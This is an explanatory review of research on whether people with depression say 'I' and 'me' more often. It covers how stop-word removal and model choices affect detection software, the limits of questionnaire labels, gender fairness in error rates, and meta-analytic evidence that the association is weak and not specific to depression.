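# Pronouns and Stop Words as Signals of Depression and as Markers of Demographic Groups

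## How text becomes a depression prediction

People with depression use the words "I", "me" and "my" somewhat more often than other people. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich, 2018) traces this observation to speech studies from 1981. A recent survey, *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025), still lists it among the most recognised verbal signs of depression. Software that estimates depression from social media posts, essays or survey answers often uses it.

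Words that signal depression can also vary for other reasons, which can distort the prediction. Suppose a program treats every "I" and "my" as evidence of depression, and women in the sample use those words more than men whatever their mood. It will then give a well woman a higher estimate than an equally well man, and it may miss a depressed man who uses few of them. *Using Open-Ended Stressor Responses to Predict Depressive Symptoms across Demographics* (Aguirre, Dredze and Resnik, 2022) found a similar gap in 2,607 survey answers about the writer's biggest source of stress, with "I'm", "my", "me" and "myself" more typical of women's answers than of men's. The comparison did not hold mood constant, and the women surveyed also had depressive symptoms more often, so the gap may reflect both gender and depression. A program given only the words cannot separate the two.

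First-person singular use is the share of a text's words that are "I", "me", "my", "mine" or "myself". Some routine decisions about how to prepare the text determine whether the depression prediction can use this share.

### Why programs delete common words

Pronouns, articles, prepositions, auxiliary verbs and negations are function words, which serve a grammatical role rather than naming things, qualities or actions. Function words are few but very frequent, so most of them are also stop words, very common words that a program deletes before analysis using a stop list. *Stop words*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning with text, credits Hans Peter Luhn with coining the term in 1960.

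The practice of removing stop words comes from search engines. A search system stores, for each word, a record of every document that contains it. For "the", that record covers nearly the whole collection, so it takes up a lot of space without helping anyone find anything. University of Chicago Library's *Stop Word Considerations* gives the extreme case of a search box that joins words with "or", where a query for a journal title that includes "the" would return every record containing "the". Stanford NLP's *Dropping common terms* describes the usual remedy, which was to sort all words by frequency, list the most frequent, remove some from the list by hand and discard the rest.

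Search engineers have since largely stopped removing stop words. Their lists shrank from 200 or 300 words to about ten and then, in most web search, to none, because compression reduced the space common words took up and better weighting kept them from harming the results. Removing stop words could also obscure a query's meaning, as when "flights to London" loses its direction without "to".

The habit continued in text classification, where a program sorts texts into categories. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) describes stop-word removal as the most common preprocessing step in the literature, and explains that these words appear in texts on any subject. That is a good reason to remove them when separating sports news from financial news, but a poor one when inferring the writer's state, which may show in texts on any subject. Removing them can also discard much of the text, since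 stop words made up about half of all words in the spoken or written narratives used in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025).

The right stop-word list depends on the task. *Investigating Large Language Models' Linguistic Abilities for Text Preprocessing* (2025) gives "I" and "me" as typical stop words, but notes that people who classify the sentiment of tweets often keep "not". Aguirre and colleagues removed the pronouns from a standard English list because people with depression use them differently. Ready-made lists also have faults and inconsistencies.

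### What counts as depression

Training this kind of program requires texts whose writers have already been labeled as depressed or not depressed. Researchers assign the labels using questionnaires, clinical interviews, or writers' own statements online, and these methods do not identify the same people.

The most common questionnaire is the PHQ-9, the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire. Each item asks how often one symptom of depression has bothered the respondent over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". The total is the depression score, which ranges from 0 to 27. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) proposed that mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression begin at scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20. Most researchers who want a yes-or-no label classify respondents who score 10 or higher as depressed.

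A score of 10 or more is not a diagnosis of major depression. Kroenke and colleagues had mental health professionals interview 580 patients who had filled in the form. Of the 41 patients with major depression, 36 had scored 10 or more, but so had 67 of the 539 without it (about half of these 67 had a lesser depressive disorder). Roughly two in three patients who scored 10 or more therefore did not have major depression. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) pooled 44 studies, with far more participants in total, and found that 24.6% scored 10 or more, while interviews identified major depression in 12.1%. One reason for the gap, according to *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025), is that a questionnaire cannot distinguish symptoms of depression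 from the same symptoms with another medical or psychological cause. Respondents may also misread the form. *Are Patients Filling Out the PHQ Screener Correctly?*, in Psychiatric News, reports a study of 349 people with moderate to severe depression who were given a shorter version. Only 12% understood the instructions as its designers intended, which was to rate how much a symptom bothered them and not merely how often it occurred.

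A clinical diagnosis adds the judgement of a trained clinician, who in a semi-structured interview asks about the symptoms, follows up on the answers, and must rule out physical illness, ordinary grief and a history of mania before diagnosing depression. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, treat such interviews as the closest research comes to clinical practice. They are also slow and expensive. *Social Behavior and Mental Health* (2021) reviewed the studies that detect depression from social media and found only one that had used clinical interviews and a few that had used questionnaires.

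Most of the rest relied on what people post. Trotzek and colleagues used a dataset from a shared task called eRisk. It contains 135 Reddit users whose posts mention a diagnosis, in phrases like "I was diagnosed with depression", and 752 randomly chosen users for comparison. Nobody could check the statements, and some of the comparison users may well have been depressed. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, note that even when researchers ask people directly about past diagnoses, the answers agree only modestly with diagnostic interviews. People who announce a diagnosis in public are also an unusual group. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026), which studies users who report ADHD or autism, lists as a limitation that its sample over-represents very active users who disclose their conditions.

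This last kind of label matters particularly for pronouns because people enter the depressed group only if they have written about themselves. In the eRisk training data, about 31% of the comparison group's messages were bare links or titles, compared with 9% of the depressed group's. A higher count of "I" in the depressed group could therefore partly reflect the difference between people who use Reddit to talk about their lives and people who use it to share news. It is hard to say how much such labels distort depression research, but they have been tested directly for schizophrenia. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained models on Twitter users who had reported a diagnosis of schizophrenia. The models did well on other users who had reported a diagnosis but poorly on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed.

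### From a sentence to a probability

The program first splits the text into tokens, the units it works with, which may be words or parts of words. For example, the invented survey answer "I don't sleep and my mother worries about me." can become ten tokens, not counting the full stop: "I", "do", "n't", "sleep", "and", "my", "mother", "worries", "about", "me".

The next step removes every word on a stop list. A thorough list, which includes pronouns, auxiliaries, prepositions, conjunctions and negations, leaves only "sleep", "mother" and "worries". First-person singular use falls from three tokens in ten to zero. The remaining words no longer show who has trouble sleeping, or whether anyone does.

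The program then counts. It keeps one column for every word in its vocabulary and enters how often the text contains that word, which discards the order of the words. Raw counts favour common words, so many programs go on to weight them by TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

weight = (times the word occurs in the text) × ln(number of texts ÷ number of texts that contain the word)

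*Stop words* calculates the logarithm for a collection of 100 texts. It is 3.22 for a word that occurs in 4 of them and 0.01 for a word that occurs in 99. If "sleep" were the rare word and "I" the common one, a single "sleep" would weigh as much as 320 uses of "I". A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero. A pronoun that isn't removed by the stop list can therefore still lose almost all its weight in the next step, unless the program also standardises its columns by rescaling them to the same spread. Aguirre and colleagues used an automatic search to decide whether to standardise.

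The next step is to fit a model. Logistic regression, the usual simple choice, multiplies each column by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting finds the coefficients that bring these probabilities closest to the training labels. If texts labeled "depressed" contain more "my" than the others, "my" will tend to get a positive coefficient, and each "my" then raises the estimate regardless of who wrote it.

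Someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.5, and the program flags a writer as depressed when the predicted probability is above it. A lower threshold catches more of the writers who are depressed but also wrongly flags more of those who aren't. The PHQ-9 has the same tradeoff. Judged against the interviews in Kroenke and colleagues' study, a cut-off of 9 caught 95% of patients with major depression and wrongly included 16% of the other patients, while a cut-off of 15 caught 68% and wrongly included 5%.

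Two other approaches recur in this research. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a program with a built-in dictionary that assigns words to categories such as first-person singular pronouns, negative emotion or family, and reports what share of a text falls into each. It needs no stop list, since function words are among the things it measures, and it does not give "I" words less weight for being common. Researchers can also compute the rate of "I" words themselves. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) keeps all stop words for this purpose and counts first-person singular pronouns per hundred tokens. Researchers can add a rate from either method to a logistic regression as another feature.

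Developers train neural language models such as BERT on very large amounts of ordinary text, and researchers then adjust them on the labelled examples. These models represent each token as a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "my" has different representations in "my fault" and "my turn". They also use information from word order and grammar. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* gives this as a reason to keep stop words, since the models' training text normally included them and removing them makes "looked for a slipper" and "looked at a slipper" the same phrase. However, no single coefficient belongs to "I", so researchers have to run experiments to find out how much the pronoun matters to a prediction.

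### How to measure success and error

Studies that relate pronoun use directly to a depression score, without a threshold, usually report a correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 0 the two quantities have no linear relation, and at 1 they rise together exactly along a straight line. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear relation with the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1% of the variation.

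Yes-or-no predictions require counts. The counts below are invented and continue the example of the program that relies on "I" and "my". Each group has 100 people, 20 of whom are depressed.

| | Depressed and flagged | Depressed and missed | Not depressed but flagged | Not depressed and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 16 | 4 | 24 | 56 |
| Men | 10 | 10 | 8 | 72 |

The true positive rate is the share of depressed people whom the program flags. Here it flags 16 of 20 depressed women (80%) and 10 of 20 depressed men (50%). This rate is called sensitivity in medical papers and recall in machine-learning papers. The false positive rate is the share of people without depression whom the program flags, here 24 of 80 women (30%) and 8 of 80 men (10%). Specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate. When the same threshold is applied to two groups, the group that says "I" more tends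 to have higher true and false positive rates, as the women do here.

Papers often condense the counts into a single figure, F1. It combines recall with precision, the share of flagged people who really are depressed:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

A perfect program has an F1 of 1. Many studies report the macro F1, which is the average of the F1 for the depressed and the F1 for the non-depressed. Random guessing between two groups of equal size gives a macro F1 of about 0.5. For the stress survey, Aguirre and colleagues report 0.55 with logistic regression and 0.62 with the best neural model, so neither model predicted depression well from people's accounts of what troubles them.

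In the table, F1 for the depressed class is 0.53 for both women and men. By that measure the program performs equally well for both groups, although it misses half of the depressed men and wrongly flags three times as many healthy women as healthy men. Equalised odds is a stricter condition. It requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, and this program fails on both. A weaker condition requires only equal true positive rates. Aguirre and colleagues considered the weaker condition for a screening tool that decides who gets care first, because it would give depressed people in every group the same chance of being found. They chose equalised odds instead, because the weaker condition rewards models that find many depressed people, however many others they flag by mistake. Where care is scarce, they argue, resources could then go only to the majority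 community.

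## How strongly pronoun use is associated with depression

Researchers have pooled the studies on depression and first-person singular pronoun use several times and found a weak positive association each time. Edwards and Holtzman (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use*, combined 21 correlations from 3,758 people and found an average r of 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of plausible values) from 0.10 to 0.16. An r of 0.13 means that depression accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how often people say "I", "me" and "my".

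Pooled results can exaggerate an effect if researchers publish only the studies that find it. Edwards and Holtzman therefore included many unpublished correlations, and found no reliable difference between these and the published ones. Their interval comes from a fixed-effects analysis, which assumes that every study estimates the same true correlation and that results differ only by chance. Later work suggests that the correlation depends on what people are writing about. If so, the interval describes the average correlation, and a new kind of text could easily give one outside it.

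### The six-lab study

Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues (2019), in *Depression, Negative Emotionality, and Self-Referential Language*, pooled data on 4,754 participants from six laboratories in the United States and Germany. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick the analysis with the most striking result. They found a correlation of 0.10 between pronoun use and depression, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.13. This isn't a fully independent check on the earlier figure, because Edwards and Holtzman worked on both syntheses and the two may share some data.

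Tackman and colleagues had enough participants to look at the pronouns separately. "I" and "me" were associated with depression, but the possessive "my" was not. The association appeared when people wrote or spoke about personal matters, their current thoughts or their identity, but not when the subject was impersonal. *Frequent 'I-Talk' May Signal Proneness to Emotional Distress* (Blue, 2018), a university news report on the study, gives a recent breakup as an example of a personal subject and describing a picture as an example of an impersonal one.

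The result for "my" complicates the use of software such as LIWC, whose first-person singular category counts "my" and "mine" together with "I" and "me". This mixes words that are somewhat informative about depression with words that may not be. "My" was also more typical of women in the stress survey, so a program that relies on it could detect gender more than depression.

Neither synthesis found that gender changed the correlation much. This is evidence against a large slope difference, in which first-person singular use rises more with depression in one group than in another. It does not rule out a level difference, in which two groups differ in average use even when they are equally depressed. If women say "I" more than men at every level of depression, the correlation can be the same for both while the error rates differ. Edwards and Holtzman's conclusion that the marker appears useful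 "across demographic lines" therefore goes further than their result on gender supports.

### Depression or distress in general

Tackman and colleagues also measured negative emotionality, a lasting tendency to feel distressing emotions such as anxiety, anger and sadness. People who score high on it are more likely to be depressed, so either depression or negative emotionality could explain the pronoun use. When the researchers held negative emotionality constant, the association between depression and first-person singular use shrank substantially, but the association with negative emotionality did not when they held depression constant. They concluded that first-person singular use is better understood as a marker of proneness to distress than of depression specifically.

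*Notes from the Underground*, a later synthesis of personality research, fits this conclusion. It reports that first-person singular use correlates at 0.10 with depression, 0.14 with rumination (repeatedly going over the same troubles) and 0.15 with neuroticism, a trait very close to negative emotionality. These correlations differ little, and they don't suggest that first-person singular use is tied specifically to depression.

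A screening program that flags people for saying "I" a lot will therefore flag some who are anxious or easily upset but not depressed. Using more features does not necessarily solve this problem. In *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022) trained a model on many features of tweets by 1,006 people who had filled in questionnaires about depression and eight other aspects of mental health. The model predicted depression only weakly, and its predictions were not specific to depression.

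### A larger estimate from smaller studies

Tølbøll (2019), in *Linguistic features in depression*, found higher figures. A search yielded 26 papers, and colleagues contributed two unpublished ones. Twenty-two studies from these papers, with 1,842 participants, had usable results on pronouns. Tølbøll included only studies that assessed depression with an established questionnaire or interview, which excluded research that inferred depression from posts alone.

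Ten of the studies compared depressed people with healthy ones. Their pooled effect, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.44 (interval 0.30 to 0.59). The other twelve correlated pronoun use with symptom severity, and their pooled r was 0.19 (0.10 to 0.27).

Study design probably explains part of the gap between Tølbøll's estimates and the others. Comparing patients with healthy volunteers leaves out most people with mild symptoms, who would reduce the difference between the groups. The studies were also small (the largest pronoun study Tølbøll lists had 218 participants), and small studies tend to be published when their results happen to be large. Tølbøll found no obvious sign of this bias, but the test has little chance of detecting it among ten or twelve studies. About half of the variation among the twelve correlations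 was more than chance would produce, and neither the participants' age nor whether they spoke or wrote explained it. The six-lab figure of 0.10 is the safer estimate because it comes from more people and a plan fixed in advance.

In Tølbøll's analysis, pronouns were about as informative about the severity of depression as emotion words, whose correlations with severity were 0.12 for negative words and −0.21 for positive ones. This may be why first-person language stands out in reviews. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, which summarises 21 earlier reviews of mood disorders, calls it the most consistent finding on language in depression. "Consistent" here describes the direction of the effect, not its size, and reviews of the same topic tend to count many of the same studies.

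### How the subject of the text changes the association

*Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* (Tuck, Zhu and Thompson, August 2026) tested the role of subject matter directly. The experiment randomly assigned 457 American students to write for three minutes about either the saddest or the happiest experience they could think of, while matching music played. Among those who wrote about something sad, students with more depressive symptoms used more first-person singular pronouns (r = 0.15). Among those who wrote about something happy, the correlation was not statistically significant (r = −0.05). The difference between the two correlations was significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.037).

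What students wrote about affected their pronoun use much more than their depressive symptoms did. First-person singular pronouns made up 10.5% of the words in the sad narratives and 8.3% in the happy ones, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. A student whose depression score was one standard deviation above average used about 0.6 percentage points more of them in a sad narrative, which is less than one extra "I" in a narrative of average length (120 words). If a program compares one person's sad post with another person's cheerful post, the difference in pronoun use will mostly reflect what they chose to write about.

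Earlier studies found similar results. *Linguistic analysis of the autobiographical memories of individuals with major depressive disorder* (Himmelstein, Barb and colleagues, 2018) found no overall difference between depressed and healthy people in the use of "I", "me" and "mine", but depressed people used "I" more in negative memories and healthy people used it more in positive ones. *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also found that students with symptoms used more first-person singular pronouns when they recalled something negative. The pattern may also depend on who else is in the memory. *Depressed Individuals Use Negative Self-Focused Language When Recalling Recent Interactions* (Nalabandian and Ireland, 2019) found it in accounts of time spent with romantic partners, but not with family or friends.

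### Routine visits to the doctor

Most researchers in this area ask people to write or talk about themselves. In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) instead used ordinary conversation from 1,108 primary care visits recorded in the Puget Sound region of Washington State between 2002 and 2006. They classed the 253 patients who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 as depressed. First-person singular pronouns made up 6.92% of the depressed patients' words and 6.53% of the other patients' words. The reported test statistic implies a d of about 0.22, close to what we would expect from the large syntheses, even though depression was rarely the reason for the visit. The transcripts came from speech-recognition software with a high error rate, which may have hidden part of the difference.

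Doctors also said "I" slightly more when the patient was depressed (5.80% against 5.52%), perhaps because they unconsciously adapt to how patients talk. In transcripts that combine both speakers, the reported gap is wider than for either speaker alone (6.27% against 5.59%). This is hard to explain, because patients would have to supply under a tenth of the words in visits without depression and about two fifths in visits with depression. Across all visits, they supplied about 45% on average. The comparison based on patients' speech alone is therefore more trustworthy.

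Chen and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on all of LIWC's categories, not just the pronouns, and measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen depressed person higher than a randomly chosen non-depressed person. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model reached only 0.557 on the patients' speech alone. It reached 0.742 on the combined transcripts, but whatever widened the pronoun gap there may also have raised this figure. A large language model, GPT-OSS, reached 0.736 from the patients' words alone without any training on these visits, so the conversations contained considerably more information about depression than the word-category model captured.

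### Studies that found nothing or the reverse

If the true correlation is 0.13, a study needs about 460 participants to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A study with 100 participants will miss the correlation about three times in four. Many studies should therefore find no significant correlation even if the association is real. Two studies that Tølbøll cites as failing to find it had 57 and 85 participants.

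*M.I.N.I.-KID interviews with adolescents* (Jarvers, Ecker and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the syntheses, but it may well contain a labelling error. It reports that in diagnostic interviews with 40 depressed and 13 healthy adolescents in Germany, the healthy group used more first-person singular pronouns, 206 against 88. The difference remained significant after adjustment for the length of the answers. However, the paper also gives 169 uses of "I" by the depressed group, which is more than the 88 first-person singular pronouns it gives for that group altogether. The total might leave out "I", but the test statistic is negative, and everywhere else in the paper where the direction is clear, a negative sign means that patients scored higher. Swapping the two groups' totals would remove both problems and make the result agree with the usual finding.

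*The Expressions of Depression and Anxiety in Chinese Psycho-counseling* (2025) found no relation between clients' depression scores and their first-person singular use, which averaged 5.3% of words with a standard deviation of 2.3. Everyone in the sample had sought counselling, so their levels of depression may have varied too little to show a relation. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* and *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* also reported null results, in Korean and Turkish, languages in which speakers often leave out the word for "I".

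Some studies find an association in one analysis but not in another. *Neural correlates of depression-related smartphone language use in adolescents* reports that first-person pronouns in teenagers' phone messages rose with their symptom scores but did not differ significantly between those with and without a diagnosis of major depression. The estimate for diagnosis was also positive, so this looks more like a lack of precision than a contradiction. *Fabla*, a study of spoken and typed diaries, found a correlation of 0.31 in the spoken diaries and no significant correlation in the typed ones. With 73 people, though, the plausible range for the spoken diaries ran from 0.08 to 0.50, and the correlation was no longer significant after correction for the 36 comparisons in the analysis.

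### What the correlation means for one person

To see what a correlation of 0.13 can do for an individual prediction, it helps to turn it into a difference between two groups. If half the people are depressed, the conversion is:

d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) = 0.26 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.26

The average depressed person is then about a quarter of a standard deviation above the average non-depressed person in pronoun use. This estimate assumes groups of equal size, but d is also about 0.26 if r instead describes a continuous depression score and the depressed group is the 8% of people with the highest scores.

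Now pick one depressed and one non-depressed person at random. If first-person singular use follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, the chance that the depressed person uses more of these pronouns is:

chance = Φ(d ÷ √2) = Φ(0.185) ≈ 57%

Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The √2 accounts for the variation in both people being compared. A coin toss would give 50%. The six-lab correlation of 0.10 gives 56%, and even Tølbøll's d of 0.44 gives only 62%.

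A screening program must also choose a threshold. Suppose, with invented but realistic figures, that first-person singular use averages 5.0% in people without depression and 5.5% in people with it, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in both groups. Suppose also that 8% of the population is depressed. The table gives the results for three thresholds.

| Flag people whose first-person singular use is above | Depressed people flagged | Non-depressed people flagged | Share of flagged people who are depressed |
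|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 9.4% |
| 7% | 22.7% | 15.9% | 11.0% |
| 9% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 13.3% |

In a group of 1,000 people, 80 of them depressed, the program with a 7% threshold flags 18 of the 80 and wrongly flags 146 of the other 920. About 11% of the people it flags are depressed, compared with 8% of the whole group. Raising the threshold to 9% improves that share slightly, but the program then finds only about 3 of the 80. At the rates Kroenke and colleagues found, the PHQ-9 would find about 70 of the 80, and 38% of the people it flagged would be depressed.

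Popular accounts can make the difference sound larger. Blue reports that the average person speaks about 16,000 words a day, of which about 1,400 are first-person singular pronouns, and that people prone to distress may use up to 2,000. That last figure is an upper limit. A gap of half a percentage point, as in the example, is 80 words a day.

Very short texts make individual predictions harder still. If each word were an independent draw, the number of first-person singular pronouns in a 120-word narrative like those Tuck and colleagues collected would vary by chance with a standard deviation of more than three words. They found that a difference of one standard deviation in depression corresponded to a difference of less than one word. Longer texts reduce this noise, but they do not remove lasting differences between people or differences in what they talk about. The patients in Chen and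 colleagues' recordings averaged about 1,000 words each, and the two groups still overlapped almost completely.

Comparing a person's texts with their own earlier ones would avoid the problem of lasting differences between people, but there is little evidence yet that this works. *Linguistic style as a digital marker for depression severity*, a pilot study, followed patients through sleep deprivation therapy, which can change symptoms quickly, and collected repeated speech samples and ratings of how they felt. First-person singular use rose slightly with negative mood, but its association with depressive symptoms was not significant. *Using language in social media posts to study the network dynamics of depression longitudinally*, which tracked depression-related language on Twitter, concludes that such data would never be good enough for predictions about individuals.

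## Why people with depression say "I" more often

Depression and first-person singular use have a correlation of about 0.1, but this doesn't explain why they are related. Researchers have offered four main explanations. Depression may keep people's attention on themselves, or distress of any kind may do so. Depressed people may have fewer other people to talk about, or people prone to depression may talk about themselves to get attention. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different results for anxious people, happy memories and the word "we".

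### Attention that stays on the self

The best-known explanation is a 1987 theory by the psychologists Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg, who proposed that depression can follow when a person loses an important source of self-worth, such as a job, and cannot let go of it. After a setback, people compare their situation with the one they want. This helps if it leads them to recover what they lost or give up on it. A person who can do neither keeps comparing, so their attention stays on themselves and their shortcomings. That makes them feel worse and blame themselves, which deepens the depression. In time this self-focused attention becomes a habit that appears after bad events but not after good ones.

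The last step in this chain is the assumption that people who attend to themselves more also mention themselves more. Experimenters have relied on this link in both directions. Davis and Brock (1975) used first-person pronouns to check whether they had made participants more self-aware, and Fenigstein and Levine (1984) had participants write texts containing "I" words to make them more self-focused.

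Rude, Gortner and Pennebaker (2004) compared essays about coming to college by students who were currently depressed, formerly depressed or never depressed. The currently depressed students used "I" and negative words more than the never-depressed students. The formerly depressed students did not differ from the never-depressed students over the whole essay, but their use of "I" increased as they wrote and was significantly higher than the never-depressed students' in the final part. The researchers had predicted this because they thought people who have been depressed keep some of the habit after they recover. This finding is weaker evidence than the main comparison because it rests on one part of each essay.

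Rumination is a form of self-focused attention, so people who ruminate more should say "I" more. Stade, Ungar and colleagues (2023), in *Perseverative thinking is associated with features of spoken language*, tested this with 188 adults in Philadelphia. Of these, 148 had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder (persistent worry that is hard to control) as their main diagnosis, and 40 had never had a mental disorder. Interviewers asked them about recent problems with family, work, health and other parts of life. About three weeks later, the participants filled in four questionnaires on worry and rumination. Those with higher combined scores had used more first-person singular pronouns in the interview. The standardised coefficient (β), which works much like a correlation, was 0.25 (interval 0.11 to 0.38).

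This result fits the theory, but depression rather than rumination might explain the pronoun use. People who ruminate a lot are more often depressed, and the analysis adjusted for age and sex but not for depression. The researchers had also expected people who ruminate to talk more about the past, but found no sign of this (β = −0.02). However, the interview questions asked everyone about recent events, which could have hidden a difference.

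### Sad memories and happy ones

If self-focused attention becomes a habit only after bad events, depressed people should say "I" more than healthy people when they recall bad events, but not when they recall good ones. *Linguistic analysis of the autobiographical memories of individuals with major depressive disorder* compared 45 unmedicated depressed adults with 61 healthy adults. Participants lay in a brain scanner and recalled a memory for each of 60 cue words, such as "success", "danger" and "journal". Afterwards they described the memories aloud to an experimenter, who typed them out. The table gives the group averages.

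| Type of memory | "I", depressed | "I", healthy | Words, depressed | Words, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 13.4 | 7.84 | 166 | 86.4 |
| Positive | 8.46 | 12.3 | 164 | 237 |
| Neutral | 9.36 | 7.43 | 67.7 | 59.2 |

The difference was not significant for neutral memories. For negative memories it was very large (d = 1.41), more than five times the d of 0.26 that the pooled correlation implies. For positive memories it was almost as large in the opposite direction, whereas the theory predicted only no excess.

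These results are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the figures are percentages or counts. LIWC normally reports percentages, but the paper describes its figures as counts. If they are counts, the length of the descriptions explains almost all of the results. Dividing the count of "I" by the number of words gives about 5.2% for both groups in positive memories, and 8.1% for depressed people against 9.1% for healthy people in negative ones. Depressed people would then have said more about bad memories without using "I" at a higher rate. If the figures are percentages, the results hold, but they are far larger than those of any other study described here.

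Himmelstein and colleagues also suggest why Edwards and Holtzman's pooled correlation was so small. They argue that depressed people recall more negative memories, which could have produced the correlation in studies that did not account for the type of memory. Tuck and colleagues tested part of this argument by randomly assigning students a sad or happy topic, so students with more symptoms were no more likely to get the sad one. Within the sad narratives, students with more symptoms still used more first-person singular pronouns, so a preference for sad topics cannot be the whole explanation.

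Tuck and colleagues also expected students with more symptoms to use fewer of these pronouns in happy narratives. The correlation was too close to zero to support either that prediction or the large reversal in the 2018 study.

Wang and colleagues asked 61 students in Shanghai to describe their saddest and happiest experiences. In the sad accounts, first-person singular pronouns made up 5.7% of the words used by students with depressive symptoms and 4.1% of those used by the other students. Wang and colleagues conclude that the difference arises only in negative accounts, but the gap did not differ significantly between sad and happy accounts, so the data do not establish this. There is reasonably good evidence that depressed people say "I" more in sad accounts, but the evidence that they do not do so in happy ones comes mainly from Tuck and colleagues' experiment, where the difference between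 the two conditions was only moderately clear.

The music in that experiment may also have changed students' mood, and mood rather than the memory might explain the difference between the conditions. Tuck and colleagues ran an analysis they had not planned in advance, adjusting for each student's change in mood, and the difference remained. They concluded that the type of event mattered, not the mood the task produced. The adjustment accounts only for a passing change in mood, not for a lasting tendency to feel distressed, which is central to the next explanation.

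### Distress in general

Any lasting distress, not just depression, might turn people's attention inward and lead them to say "I" more. If so, anxious people who are not depressed should say "I" about as much as depressed people do, and the association with depression should disappear once researchers control for other kinds of distress. The six-lab study by Tackman and colleagues supports this explanation, since the association shrank substantially when they controlled for negative emotionality.

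A study comparing depression with anxiety gave a different result. *Depression and Anxiety Have Distinct and Overlapping Language Patterns* (Stade, Ungar and colleagues, 2023) analysed interviews with 486 adults. Of these, 61 had major depression without generalised anxiety disorder, 106 had the anxiety disorder without depression, 167 had both and 152 had neither. The study used the same laboratory and interview questions as the rumination study, so it probably shared many of the same participants. Trained interviewers rated the severity of each disorder from 0 to 8.

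Taken separately, both disorders went with higher first-person singular use (β = 0.24 for depression and 0.15 for anxiety). But the two severity ratings correlated at 0.55, so an anxious person was also likely to be depressed. With anxiety held constant, the association with depression was still 0.17. With depression held constant, the association with anxiety was no longer significant. The published figures, leaving aside the adjustment for age and sex, imply that little of it remained:

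(0.15 − 0.24 × 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55²) ≈ 0.03

Words for negative emotion, such as "bad" and "difficult", showed the opposite pattern. They were more strongly associated with anxiety (0.23) than with depression (0.13), and only the association with anxiety remained after the same adjustment. If people said "I" more simply because they felt bad, the pronouns and the emotion words should have shown the same pattern.

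When the researchers used diagnoses instead of severity ratings, depression was still associated with first-person singular pronouns, but not after they adjusted for anxiety. The analysis may have lacked statistical power, because a yes-or-no diagnosis contains less information than a severity rating. Stade and colleagues conclude that first-person singular use is partly a sign of distress common to depression and anxiety and partly specific to depression.

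Their result and the six-lab result may both be right, because negative emotionality is broader than generalised anxiety disorder. It also includes proneness to sadness and anger, which still vary considerably between people when researchers control only for the anxiety disorder. First-person singular use could be linked to something that depression shares more with negative emotionality than with worry. To find out, researchers would have to measure depression, negative emotionality and worry in the same people.

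General distress and self-focused attention are partly compatible explanations, because distress could raise first-person singular use by making people attend to themselves. Stade and colleagues cite a synthesis by Mor and Winquist (2002), which found that self-focused attention accompanies both anxiety and depression but is more closely related to depression. Stade and colleagues likewise found that first-person singular use was more closely related to depression than to anxiety.

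### Fewer other people to talk about

Depressed people often withdraw from others. They may then have fewer shared activities to describe and feel less part of a group, so they would say "we" less and "I" more. Stirman and Pennebaker (2001) found that poets who died by suicide had used more first-person singular pronouns in their poems than other poets, and suggested that these poets saw themselves as separate individuals rather than as part of a social world. If withdrawal explains why depressed people say "I" more, their use of "we" should fall as their symptoms worsen.

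Several studies have not found this fall in "we". *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* examined chats with krisenchat, a counselling service for children and adolescents. Users who said "I" more were more likely to have psychiatric symptoms, but saying "we" did not predict symptoms. "We" was the rarest word type analysed, which makes a small difference hard to detect. Tuck and colleagues used a broader category of affiliation words, which includes "together" as well as "we". Its correlation with depressive symptoms was −0.01 in sad narratives and −0.11 in happy ones, and neither was significant.

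In the rumination study, Stade and colleagues trained a model to predict worry and rumination from language, and more frequent use of "we" raised the predicted scores rather than lowering them. They suggest that people may have been describing conflicts or shared problems, as in "we were fighting". So "we" is a poor measure of closeness when an interviewer has asked about difficulties.

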